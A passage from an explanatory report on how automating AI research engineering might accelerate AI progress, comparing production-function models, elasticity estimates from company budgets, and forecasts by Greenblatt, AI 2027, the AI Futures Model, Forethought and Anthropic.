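Greenblatt also described how the ceiling could still be low. Extra compute might always help, while labor multiplies what the compute achieves only up to some cap, because at some point nobody can design a better experiment. He called this model somewhat plausible. Under it, Bob could be a disaster and free engineering could still bring only a modest gain, but the model doesn't determine how close today's companies are to the cap.

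### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which Greenblatt wrote with help from Eli Lifland, compares three companies that use the same total amount of compute, measured in years of work by Nvidia's H100 chips.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
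| Quality of staff | Median employee of a frontier company | Today's staff after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp represents a laboratory with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times faster than a person. It gets 50 years because those researchers would experience one calendar year as 50. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. He then argues that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should matter at least as much as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and guesses that it would speed up progress about 20 times.

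He made the comparison less favorable to his own argument in one respect. Extra workers get in each other's way more as their number grows, so he cut the workforce only fivefold to get SlowCorp but multiplied it by 50 in the other direction. He calculated that the two changes have equal effects if the value of a workforce rises as its size to the power 0.7 below the starting size and 0.3 above it.

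Putting those figures into the CES function shows how much the argument depends on r. Ignoring differences in quality, SlowCorp has about 150 times less effective labor than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times more. Under Cobb-Douglas with a = 0.5, SlowCorp is about 12 times slower and AutomatedCorp about 13 times faster, close to the symmetry Greenblatt expects. With r = −0.4, SlowCorp is 37 times slower and AutomatedCorp only 4 times faster. Amdahl's law produces a stronger form of this asymmetry.

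Greenblatt anticipated this objection and illustrated it with wheat, which needs land and water. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water loses most of its crop, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. If companies have already balanced their spending between staff and chips, taking away labor should hurt more than adding labor helps. He doubts the effect is large, because compute for research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet without making labor useless. He also imagines aliens who really are as slow as SlowCorp's staff. They could reason the same way and wrongly conclude that they were already near the point where more labor stops helping. Without a detailed account of where that point lies, he sees no reason to think that present-day humans would be right to conclude the same.

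*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* lists other possible asymmetries. People struggle to accomplish anything in a week, so SlowCorp may do worse than its labor alone would suggest. The quality of the best researchers may also matter more than that of the median. SlowCorp loses NormalCorp's best people, whereas AutomatedCorp mostly raises everyone else to their level. Both effects would make the step down from NormalCorp to SlowCorp hurt progress more than the step up to AutomatedCorp helps it.

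One commenter objected that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and wouldn't know how to use them, because AI research has gradually adapted to the current ratio of labor to compute. In a world that had always had few researchers and abundant chips, laboratories would have automated their searches for good settings long ago and designed training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp would be much more capable in that world, so its contrast with NormalCorp would be weaker evidence of the value of labor. The commenter couldn't guess how fast that SlowCorp would progress, and thought the intuition was no longer reliable at that point. Another commenter expected a thousand research groups to produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and considered a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt answered that even with a severe penalty for working in parallel, 50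 times as many researchers would be worth a fivefold gain in speed, on top of the fiftyfold gain they start with.

Davidson returned to near-frontier experiments and asked whether researchers could have invented reasoning models by running any number of tests on models as small as GPT-2. He suspected that they could have learned nothing from models that small. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, so that it would have enough compute to run many tests at nearly full scale. He estimated that this might mean giving up a factor of 1,000 in training compute, equivalent to a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. That is a large sacrifice for a company that is ten times faster, and too large for one that is only twice as fast. The approach would therefore do little for a laboratory whose only advantage is free engineering.

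### Reading elasticities off a budget

The ceilings depend on a as much as on r, and company budgets offer a way to estimate a. A company that wants the most progress for its money will shift spending between staff and chips until the last dollar on each brings the same amount. This is why labor's share of the budget equals its elasticity in the cost-share rule of Cunningham and colleagues:

a = wL/(wL + cK),

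where w is the wage and c is the price of a unit of compute.

For OpenAI in 2024, the ceiling for unlimited labor depends heavily on the figure used for compute. Whitfill has cited press reports that the company spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes labor's share 41%. Using Epoch's estimate of about $4.5 billion for all development compute outside the final training runs would lower the share to 13%. With r = −0.4, the ceiling is 3.8 for the 41% share and 1.4 for the 13% share. With r = −0.2, the ceilings are 14 and 2.1. All four are well below the corresponding ceilings for a = 0.5, and they assume unlimited judgment as well as unlimited engineering.

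The method assumes that a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. Greenblatt objects that companies can't get much better employees, or ones who think ten times faster, by paying more. If the best engineers are scarce, a company may spend most of its money on chips because it can buy more of them. Labor's share of the budget then understates the benefit of faster labor. The gap could be large for free engineering, because its main benefit is speed that companies can't currently buy.

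One reader of Whitfill's work tried to estimate the mismatch for Anthropic. He guessed that doubling its researchers would raise output by a factor of 1.5, and doubling its chips by 1.18. These guesses imply that labor's elasticity is about 2.5 times that of compute, yet Anthropic appeared to spend only about 0.28 times as much on wages as on research compute. The two ratios should be equal, but they differ by a factor of nine. He suggested that the real limit on hiring might be the time needed to train and manage new staff, and that companies might be buying chips partly to serve customers or to prepare for automated research. The factor of nine is also a guess, since it depends on his guesses about productivity.

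Cunningham and colleagues argue that even when companies fail to minimize their costs, their budgets still reflect what they believe about the value of each input. Budget shares are therefore useful to know, though a company can be wrong about the value of something it has never been able to buy.

A budget for a single year also gives no information about r. For that, researchers need to see how spending changes when prices change.

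### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for such changes at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies minimize costs, the CES function implies a simple relation between relative prices and relative quantities:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/c) + constant,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, companies buy more of it per employee, and σ measures how strongly they respond. Whitfill and Wu fitted this relation to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and allowed for fixed differences between the companies.

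The estimate for σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, companies use six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute relative to labor halves. Labor and compute are then strong substitutes, with r about 0.6, so adding labor can raise output without limit even if compute is fixed.

Whitfill and Wu also estimated a version that replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory, σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the inputs are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

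If a company starts from a = 0.5 and quadruples its labor with the same compute, its progress speeds up by a factor of 2.3 if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is zero. Adding still more labor would keep speeding up progress without limit in the first case, but would still have no effect in the second.

The results diverge because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to an employee, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they do when the cheaper input is a good substitute for the more expensive one. But training runs grew so fast that the cost of a test at a fixed fraction of their size rose faster than wages. Measured by the cost of these tests, companies were devoting a growing share of spending to the input whose price was rising, which suggests that labor could not easily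 replace it. The right conclusion depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from tests that stay small as models grow.

Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version. They have better data for the compute version, but adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the estimate drastically, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct. For that reason, they leaned toward the version with near-frontier experiments in an earlier draft, though they noted that adding a control can also make an estimate worse if both versions are wrong.

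The data on research compute are the weakest. No company publishes its research compute by year, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation fits the data almost perfectly. Real figures could change the near-zero estimate a great deal.

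The ratio itself is also doubtful. Epoch estimates that the same company used about nine times as much compute for other development work as for final training runs that year. The press figure probably counted many experiments as training. A reader calculated that the paper's method implied about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI over 2023 and 2024, although the company was known to have spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill correctly replied that an error by a constant factor leaves σ unchanged. But an error that grew or shrank as prices changed would bias the result, and such an error seems likely over a decade in which the companies changed so much.

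Other inputs also involved guesswork. Headcounts included operations and product staff. Financial statements gave total staff spending only for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, so Whitfill and Wu estimated the other wages from job postings and salary websites. They also guessed which chips each company was using. Finally, they treated all employees as interchangeable, so the estimates apply to larger workforces but much less to faster or more able ones.

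Whitfill and Wu describe their results as similar under every alternative they tried, but the compute version's estimate varies more than that suggests. With data from 2020 onward, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. With a different way of calculating compute prices, it falls to 0.89, which would make labor and compute mild complements, with r around −0.12 and a ceiling above 300 for a = 0.5. The near-frontier version's estimate stays close to zero or below in all these checks. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

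### Experiments that could settle it

Whitfill and Wu said they planned randomized trials. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible trial in which an AI company would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare their progress. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the historical data, in which companies chose their own mix of staff and chips for reasons that may also have affected their progress. The trial would be expensive because the company would have to deprive some teams of resources it thinks they need. Varying AI labor instead of human labor would make it cheaper.

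AI labor also lets companies test a wide range of inputs, which matters because the rival formulas barely differ for small changes. If a company doubles the labor of one group of teams and holds compute fixed, the speed-up should be 1.38 with r = −0.4 and 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas. No realistic number of teams would reveal that difference. With a hundredfold increase in labor, the speed-ups are 3.9 and 10, respectively. A company can't hire a hundred times as many engineers for a trial, but it could give some teams a hundred times as many coding agents, as long as the chips running the agents didn't come out of the teams' compute for experiments.

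To measure the effect of free engineering, the trial would have to vary only the supply of code. Every team would keep the same researchers to choose experiments and interpret results. The teams would also need enough time to reorganize. If Jones is right that substitution is harder in the short run, a trial lasting a few weeks would underestimate r. The teams would also have to test their discoveries at close to full scale, because methods that work only on small models would make abundant labor look more useful than it is.

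Surveys would be much cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both. The first two answers would give rough elasticities without relying on budgets, which would avoid the problem that some kinds of labor aren't for sale. The third would show whether research as a whole has diminishing returns to scale. But the survey would be almost useless for estimating r, since no manager can tell a speed-up of 1.38 from one of 1.41. Asking about a hundredfold increase would help in principle, although no manager has experienced one.

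## Estimates of how faster engineering speeds up AI progress

Nobody has run such a trial, so forecasters choose their elasticities largely by judgment. Ryan Greenblatt published one set in 2025, in a formula short enough to check by hand. The formula converts faster engineering into faster AI progress in three steps, each of which reduces the speedup.

### Three conversions

Suppose a company's research engineering becomes E times faster. This speeds up AI progress less than making all of the staff's work E times faster, because faster coding does little to help them choose experiments and interpret results. Let L be the speed-up of all labor that would have the same effect.

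Faster staff still share the same chips, so algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor A that is smaller than L. Overall AI progress speeds up by a still smaller factor, P, because it also depends on the size of training runs. Greenblatt's formula is

L = E^0.7

A = L^0.6

P = 0.65A + 0.35.

Greenblatt set the first exponent at 0.7 because he thinks engineering makes up most of the labor in AI research, and the second at 0.6 because he expects faster labor to matter somewhat more than extra compute. The last equation is a weighted average. If better methods account for 65% of the growth in what models can do, doubling the pace at which methods improve raises the overall rate by 65%. He said these values somewhat favor large speed-ups, and his central guess for the share of growth from better methods was 55%.

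| Engineering (E) | All labor (L) | Algorithmic progress (A) | Overall, 65% share | Overall, 55% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times faster | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 times | 11 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 60 times | 18 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The third row matches Greenblatt's separate remark that AI able to do research engineering cheaply and about 30 times faster than people might make overall progress three times as fast. Even 55% may be somewhat high, because the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected imply that methods contribute about 40% to 60% of the total, depending on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

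With fixed exponents, the formula's result grows without limit as engineering gets faster, so it doesn't work for free engineering. Greenblatt meant it for moderate accelerations and expected research scientists to become the bottleneck beyond them. The thirtyfold row already assumes that code can replace a lot of thinking. If it can't replace any, labor can become 11 times as fast only if engineering takes up more than 90% of staff time. In the illustrative cycle, free engineering makes labor three times as fast. The other two conversions then make algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast and overall progress 1.6 times as fast.

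Greenblatt checked his constants against AI 2027's superhuman coder, which he treated as a 60-fold speed-up in engineering. The formula gives a speed-up of about 5.5 in algorithmic progress, close to the scenario's factor of 5. He thought this was too high for engineering alone and expected about 3.5, with the AI's help on other research work making up the difference between 3.5 and 5. Few other forecasts come this close to estimating the effect of free engineering itself. With his central share, a factor of 3.5 corresponds to an overall speed-up of about 2.4.

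He also applied the formula to a less capable system, one that succeeds about half the time on self-contained engineering tasks that would take a person up to eight hours. He guessed that engineers would work about twice as fast once they had adapted to such AIs, and that overall progress would be about 1.15 times as fast. He still gave a 15% chance that the AIs would more than double the pace of overall progress, partly because they could speed it up in ways the formula leaves out, such as by producing large amounts of better training data.

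Most of the speed-up would also come late. Greenblatt modelled the overall speed-up as growing exponentially from 1.05 in 2025 to 3.6 with a superhuman coder, which he placed five years away at the unaccelerated pace. When he let the faster progress feed back into the timetable, the coder arrived after about 3.5 years, and overall progress reached twice its old speed only after three years. If this curve is right, small gains from AI coding tools are weak evidence of what fully replacing engineers would do. The curve isn't a separate check on the formula, because both depend on similar guesses about the superhuman coder.

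### A version for all labor

In April 2026 Greenblatt gave a simpler version in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay for the AI safety organization where he works. It skips the first conversion and starts from serial labor acceleration, the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. "All" includes time in meetings, writing and thinking. His formula for algorithmic progress is

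A = L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where C is the factor by which experiment compute grows. The exponents add up to one for a reason. If everyone worked ten times faster and had ten times the compute, the laboratory would do exactly what it does now in a tenth of the time, so progress should be ten times faster. That argument doesn't determine how to divide the total between labor and compute, and Greenblatt is unsure about the division. He considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too.

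Greenblatt now attributes two thirds of overall progress to better algorithms. Making labor four times as fast makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast, which with this share makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. To double overall progress, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast, which requires labor to be 5.3 times as fast. The table shows how much these results depend on the exponent and on the algorithmic share of progress.

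| Labor exponent | Overall speed-up from 4 times faster labor | Labor needed to double progress, two-thirds share | Labor needed to double progress, half share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 times | 39 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |

No value in the tenfold range from 3.7 to 39 requires an extreme assumption. Greenblatt understands that in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, labor would have to be about eight times faster for a doubling.

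Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for Anthropic in April 2026 was that AI was equivalent to a serial labor acceleration of 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. The first figure gives an overall speed-up of 1.18 with the new formula, and the second gives 1.17 with the old one. The agreement mostly shows that his views hadn't changed much between the two formulas.

The formula estimates the immediate effect on the rate of progress. It doesn't account for improvements getting harder to find as research advances. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, because beyond that a shortage of compute could matter much more than the formula's fixed exponents imply.

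It also needs L to be serial labor acceleration, which Redwood Research distinguishes from three other measures that people might call productivity uplift. The first is parallel labor acceleration, the factor by which the company would have to grow its staff to do as well without AI. Multiplying staff by some factor helps much less than speeding them up by the same factor. The second is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which is misleading if AI led staff to do low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. The third is the fraction of work that AI does. Greenblatt thinks an AI that does 90% of the work could help far less than making staff ten times faster, even though it leaves them only a tenth of the work.

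### Anthropic's factor of ten

Greenblatt was responding to a claim about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had described in an April 2026 system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had surveyed technical staff and found an average productivity uplift of around 4x compared with having no AI. It estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, because promising ideas still need compute for tests at scale. It said that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger".

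Anthropic cited its "best estimates" of the elasticity of progress to researcher output but gave no number. If uplift means serial labor acceleration, ten times the observed fourfold uplift would make labor 40 times faster. If that speeds up algorithmic progress by the required factor of 2.5, the elasticity is about 0.25. With that elasticity, the observed uplift would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

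Greenblatt was very skeptical that making labor 40 times faster would only double the pace of progress. He thought the speed-up would be far larger, and his formula puts it at more than 5 times, though 40 is slightly outside the range where he trusts the formula. An exponent of 0.25 is also below the lowest value he finds somewhat plausible.

The disagreement may be smaller than the exponents suggest. If better methods account for half of overall progress instead of two thirds, Anthropic's statement implies an exponent of 0.3, which is within Greenblatt's range. The elasticity might also fall as labor grows. Even with the two-thirds share, a CES function with r = −0.4 and a = 0.4 gives a doubling of overall progress at almost exactly 40 times the labor. That value of a is close to the 41% labor share from press reports of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Anthropic's number is a pessimistic estimate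 of labor's effect, but someone could derive it from assumptions already in the literature.

Both could also be right if the survey didn't measure serial labor acceleration. Greenblatt suggests that the answers may mostly reflect a general impression of usefulness. In that case, Anthropic meant that progress would double by the time its staff answered "40" on the same survey, whatever their true acceleration. If staff answered 4 when the true figure was 1.55, they overstated the gain over 1 about fivefold. If they overstated it by the same proportion when labor was really 5.3 times faster, they would answer about 25. If their answers instead scaled as a power of the true figure, they would answer about 200. Anthropic's 40 lies between these two estimates.

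Staff might also have been comparing AI with extra colleagues. In the AI Futures Model, multiplying the number of coders by some factor speeds up coding by only about the square root of that factor. If the same rule holds for all labor, 40 times the staff would get work done 6.3 times as fast, which Greenblatt's formula converts to an overall speed-up of about 2.2. There is no evidence that staff had this comparison in mind. However, Anthropic referred to uplift "on individual tasks", which suggests that the survey figure doesn't apply to the company's labor as a whole.

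The conversion matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of overall progress as a threshold when it assesses the risks of automated research. If the company underestimates the effect of labor, it could cross the threshold while believing it was far away. Redwood Research asks the company to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it in private. Greenblatt says that if he believed in a true fourfold serial labor acceleration, his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder would shorten from four years to about 1.3 years.

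### How AI 2027 got a factor of five

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the effect of their superhuman coder without using a production function. They assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster, so that it would take almost no time compared with the rest of a project. Then they listed what a laboratory could do with nearly unlimited code and guessed how much each change would speed up research.

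| Change | Guessed factor |
| --- | --- |
| Concentrating compute on the most important project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and idle chips | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Shared blind spots among copies of one AI | 0.8 to 1 |

Multiplying the factors in a simulation gave 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. They rounded this to 5 and called it a guess. The estimate covers only coding and running experiments. It leaves out the help that a superhuman coder might give with choosing experiments, which they noted would raise the number. By contrast, Greenblatt's estimate is 3.5 without that help and reaches 5 only when it is included.

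The interval is too narrow because the simulation draws each factor independently, which lets high draws offset low ones. Someone who is too optimistic about one use of free code is probably too optimistic about the others. The result would be 1.9 with every factor at the bottom of its range and 18 with every factor at the top. Much of the estimate also depends on concentrating compute, without which the central value falls from 5.8 to about 2.8. Judging by the illustrative cycle, researchers' thinking time could limit the gain from concentrating compute.

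Guessing the factors separately and multiplying them may also exaggerate the total. In March 2024, researchers asked five current or former employees of frontier companies to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the respondents' direct estimates of the overall speed-up averaged about 5, but the product of their estimates for separate sources averaged 14. If the factor of 5.8 is inflated to the same degree on a logarithmic scale, the corrected value is about 3.

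They ran into the same problem themselves. For a superhuman AI researcher, which also has the judgment of the best human researchers, the list of factors gave a speed-up of 417. They thought this was too high and used 25 instead, based on surveys. They kept the list for the superhuman coder, but acknowledged that its implausible result for the researcher was a reason to lower the coder's speed-up of 5.

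One of those surveys gives a separate estimate of the labor exponent. People who work 30 times faster on the same chips have a thirtieth of the compute for each day of their own experience. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how much research would slow down with a tenth of the compute, and the median answer was 0.6 of the current pace. They lowered this to 0.4 because the respondents' work seemed to need less compute than frontier research. Extrapolating to a thirtieth of the compute gave 0.22 of the current pace, so people working 30 times faster would speed up research about seven times. That corresponds to a labor exponent of 0.57, almost the same as Greenblatt's 0.55. But the unadjusted answer of 0.6 implies an exponent of about 0.78, so the two estimates agree only because of the adjustment.

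AI 2027's factor of 5 is for algorithmic progress, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with Greenblatt's figures for overall progress. If half of AI progress is algorithmic, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume elsewhere, a superhuman coder speeds up overall progress by a factor of 3. With Greenblatt's share of 65%, the factor is 3.6.

### Coding, compute and judgment in one model

In December 2025 the same group replaced these guesses with the AI Futures Model, which combines coding labor, experiment compute and research judgment explicitly. In outline, with its default settings, the calculation is

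coding speed = (coding labor)^0.5

experiment throughput = CES of coding speed and experiment compute, with r = −0.155

research effort = research judgment × experiment throughput.

The square root reflects the efficiency lost when work is divided among more coders. The value of r makes coding and compute mild complements. Judgment multiplies everything else, so neither coding nor compute caps the gains from improving it. If researchers choose experiments that are twice as valuable, research effort doubles at any level of coding and compute.

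Coding labor combines many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. The elasticity of substitution between them is one third, so the tasks AI can't do limit how much the others can add. Suppose AI does 90% of coding tasks in unlimited amounts and the human coders all move to the remaining 10%. Coding labor then rises 32-fold and coding speed 5.6-fold. If AI does only half of the tasks in the same way, coding speed rises 1.7-fold. A company could therefore report that AI does half of its coding and still have less than twice the coding speed.

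The most explicit public model of this question has a parameter for how much faster research would go with infinite coding labor, which is almost exactly the free-engineering case. The 90% interval for that parameter runs from 2.0 to 201, a roughly hundredfold range.

The midpoint of that interval on a logarithmic scale is 20. If 20 is the ceiling, the CES function with r = −0.155 gives coding speed a weight of 0.37. Coding 5.6 times faster then raises experiment throughput by a factor of 1.8, and coding 30 times faster raises it by a factor of 2.9. Reaching half the ceiling, a factor of 10, would require coding more than 40,000 times faster. A laboratory with very good coding agents could therefore see a speed-up of 3 even if free engineering would give a speed-up of 20. Nobody can check a CES function at such extremes, so the ceiling is much more speculative than the values near today's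 conditions.

The model's milestone, the automated coder, is also weaker than AI 2027's superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI that, using 5% of a company's compute, could do as much coding by itself as the company's human coders could without AI. An AI that only just meets this definition can replace the coders but doesn't outpace them. The superhuman coder is far faster and more numerous than the human coders, so it is much closer to free engineering.

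AI 2027's forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive treated labor as the only input to better methods. Adding experiment compute as an input delayed the predicted arrival by about a year. The older forecast also implied that if AI doubled research productivity, methods would improve twice as fast forever. The AI Futures Project corrected this in its new model, where improvements get harder to find as methods advance. A one-time doubling of research effort doubles the rate of improvement at first, but the laboratory then reaches the harder problems sooner and the rate falls back. Methods stay better than they would have been without the doubling.

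In the new model, AI also speeds up research less before full automation, partly because the old calculation had a bug that overstated speed-ups at intermediate levels of ability. This change and the correction for harder problems account for about two years of a five-year delay in the forecast for a superhuman coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. The rest comes from slower expected growth in compute and staff and from updated parameters. The group said changes to the model had moved its views more than new evidence had.

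Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, thinks it may still be too pessimistic because it doesn't account for companies with abundant labor shifting toward research that needs less compute. Davidson criticized simple CES functions for the same omission. Daniel Kokotajlo, another builder, worries that very fast laboratories may be limited by the time each experiment takes to run, rather than by the supply of experiment compute, as the model assumes.

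In February 2026 the evaluation group METR published a simpler, related model. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* projects 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035 in most simulations. That figure includes the effects of growing compute and the automation of nearly all research, so it can't be compared with estimates that hold compute and judgment fixed.

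### The estimates side by side

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that automating all AI research would make algorithmic progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. It assumes 30 AI systems for each human researcher, each as able as that researcher and 30 times faster. These systems handle judgment as well as engineering, so the estimates should be higher than any for engineering alone. However, Forethought thinks the systems are probably closer in ability to AI 2027's superhuman coder than to its superhuman researcher.

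The estimates aren't independent. Forethought drew on AI 2027's calculations and on the same survey of five researchers, and Greenblatt compared his 2025 constants with AI 2027's factor of 5. Agreement among them is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Some of the algorithmic progress figures in the table below are calculated from the formulas above. Where a source gives only algorithmic progress, the overall figure is based on the assumption that methods account for half of overall progress. The second row uses Greenblatt's 55% instead.

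| Source | What becomes faster | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Engineering, 2, 4 or 30 times | 1.3, 1.8 or 4.2 | 1.2, 1.5 or about 3 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Engineering, to the level of a superhuman coder | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Engineering, to the level of a superhuman coder | 5 | 3 |
| AI Futures Model, default settings | Coding, without limit | 2 to 201 | 1.5 to 101 |
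| Redwood Research | All labor, 4 times | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| Redwood Research | All labor, 5.3 times | 2.5 | 2 |
| Redwood Research, on the AI Futures Model | All labor, about 8 times | Not given | 2 |
| Anthropic | Staff productivity as surveyed, roughly 40 times | Not given | 2 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | All labor, 30 times | 7 | 4 |
| Forethought | All research, fully automated | 8 (range 2 to 32) | 4.5 (range 1.5 to 16.5) |

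## How better engineering saves experiment compute, and where the savings stop

Several of these estimates assume that a laboratory with unlimited engineering could learn more from the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up research by a factor of 1.6 to 6 by running smaller experiments, wasting less compute and testing more in each experiment. In the illustrative research cycle, free engineering and half the waiting time gave a speed-up of 2.5. Cutting the waiting time to a quarter would raise the speed-up to 3.3, but the 20 hours of thinking would keep it below 5 however short the wait became.

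### Getting more from each chip

A bug can waste days of chip time by crashing a run or quietly producing a wrong result. With unlimited engineering, a team could test every script before using the chips and monitor every run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude, the company's AI model, found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days. Faster diagnosis saves compute as well as labor, because jobs that keep crashing waste chip time.

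Optimized code gets more useful calculation out of each chip per hour. Engineers rewrite kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic operations, and store results so the chip doesn't have to compute them twice. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously made several efficiency improvements to the systems that run the company's models. Such savings can free chips for research. They also help directly with reinforcement learning, because a model has to generate many attempts at a task before it can learn from them.

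Smaller test models can save far more compute per run. A standard rule is to increase a model's size and its training data in the same proportion, so a test model a tenth of the size needs about a hundredth of the compute.

Stopping bad runs early also saves compute. Suppose a team tries ten variants in runs of 100 chip-hours each. If it stops the worst eight after 20 chip-hours each, it uses 360 chip-hours instead of 1,000. But it might discard a variant that starts slowly and would have ended up the best.

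Better scheduling reduces the time chips sit idle between jobs. Closer analysis can make whole runs unnecessary, because researchers may be able to answer several questions with one well-recorded experiment, and a searchable log of past experiments keeps teams from repeating them. But free engineering wouldn't provide all of these savings. Software can monitor every run, but it takes research judgment to decide which small models are informative and which runs are hopeless.

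### Five researchers imagine a faster company

The March 2024 interviews that Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on are the most detailed public attempt to estimate these savings. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the individual answers of the five interviewees, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined 30 AI copies of each colleague working 30 times faster. The company would have extra chips to run the copies, and compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

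The researchers first picked a project of their own that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone if research engineering had been free. Then they estimated the effect on AI progress as a whole and the gains from particular ways of saving compute. The table converts their answers to speed-up factors. The factors for bugs and smaller tests apply only to the experimental part of a project.

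| Researcher | Own past project | Overall AI progress | No bugs | Smaller tests where possible | Better allocation of staff and chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | More than from fixing bugs | About the same as from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | Very large | Small |
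| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main bottleneck. One said that jobs were already waiting for chips. Under Amdahl's law, if workers who are 30 times faster make a project go only 1.5 times faster, the project must have spent about 65% of its time on runs, compared with about 7% for a project that goes ten times faster. So the researchers may have disagreed partly because they had different projects in mind.

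They also disagreed about how much waste there is to remove. One thought that companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments. Another expected large gains from fixing poor coordination between teams. Large runs lose little time to bugs because teams usually find them in small runs first. Reinforcement learning has more bugs and would benefit more from better engineering. Small experiments often wait for someone to write the code, so free engineering would help most there. One researcher similarly said that fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular purpose) takes little compute and is limited more by skilled labor than by chips.

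In the fourth researcher's estimates, the speedup shrinks over time. Three years of progress would take 0.3 years, but ten years of progress would take three or four. After the initial burst, progress would be only about two to three times as fast as usual. One interviewee expected this kind of slowdown, in which companies would first use up the readily available improvements and then need more compute for the rest.

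Forethought found the five people through its professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario automates judgment as well as engineering, so they would presumably have given lower numbers for free engineering alone. Other bottlenecks they mentioned, such as collecting real-world data for robotics, would remain in either case.

### Two measured cases

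Anthropic gives each new model the same code optimization test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

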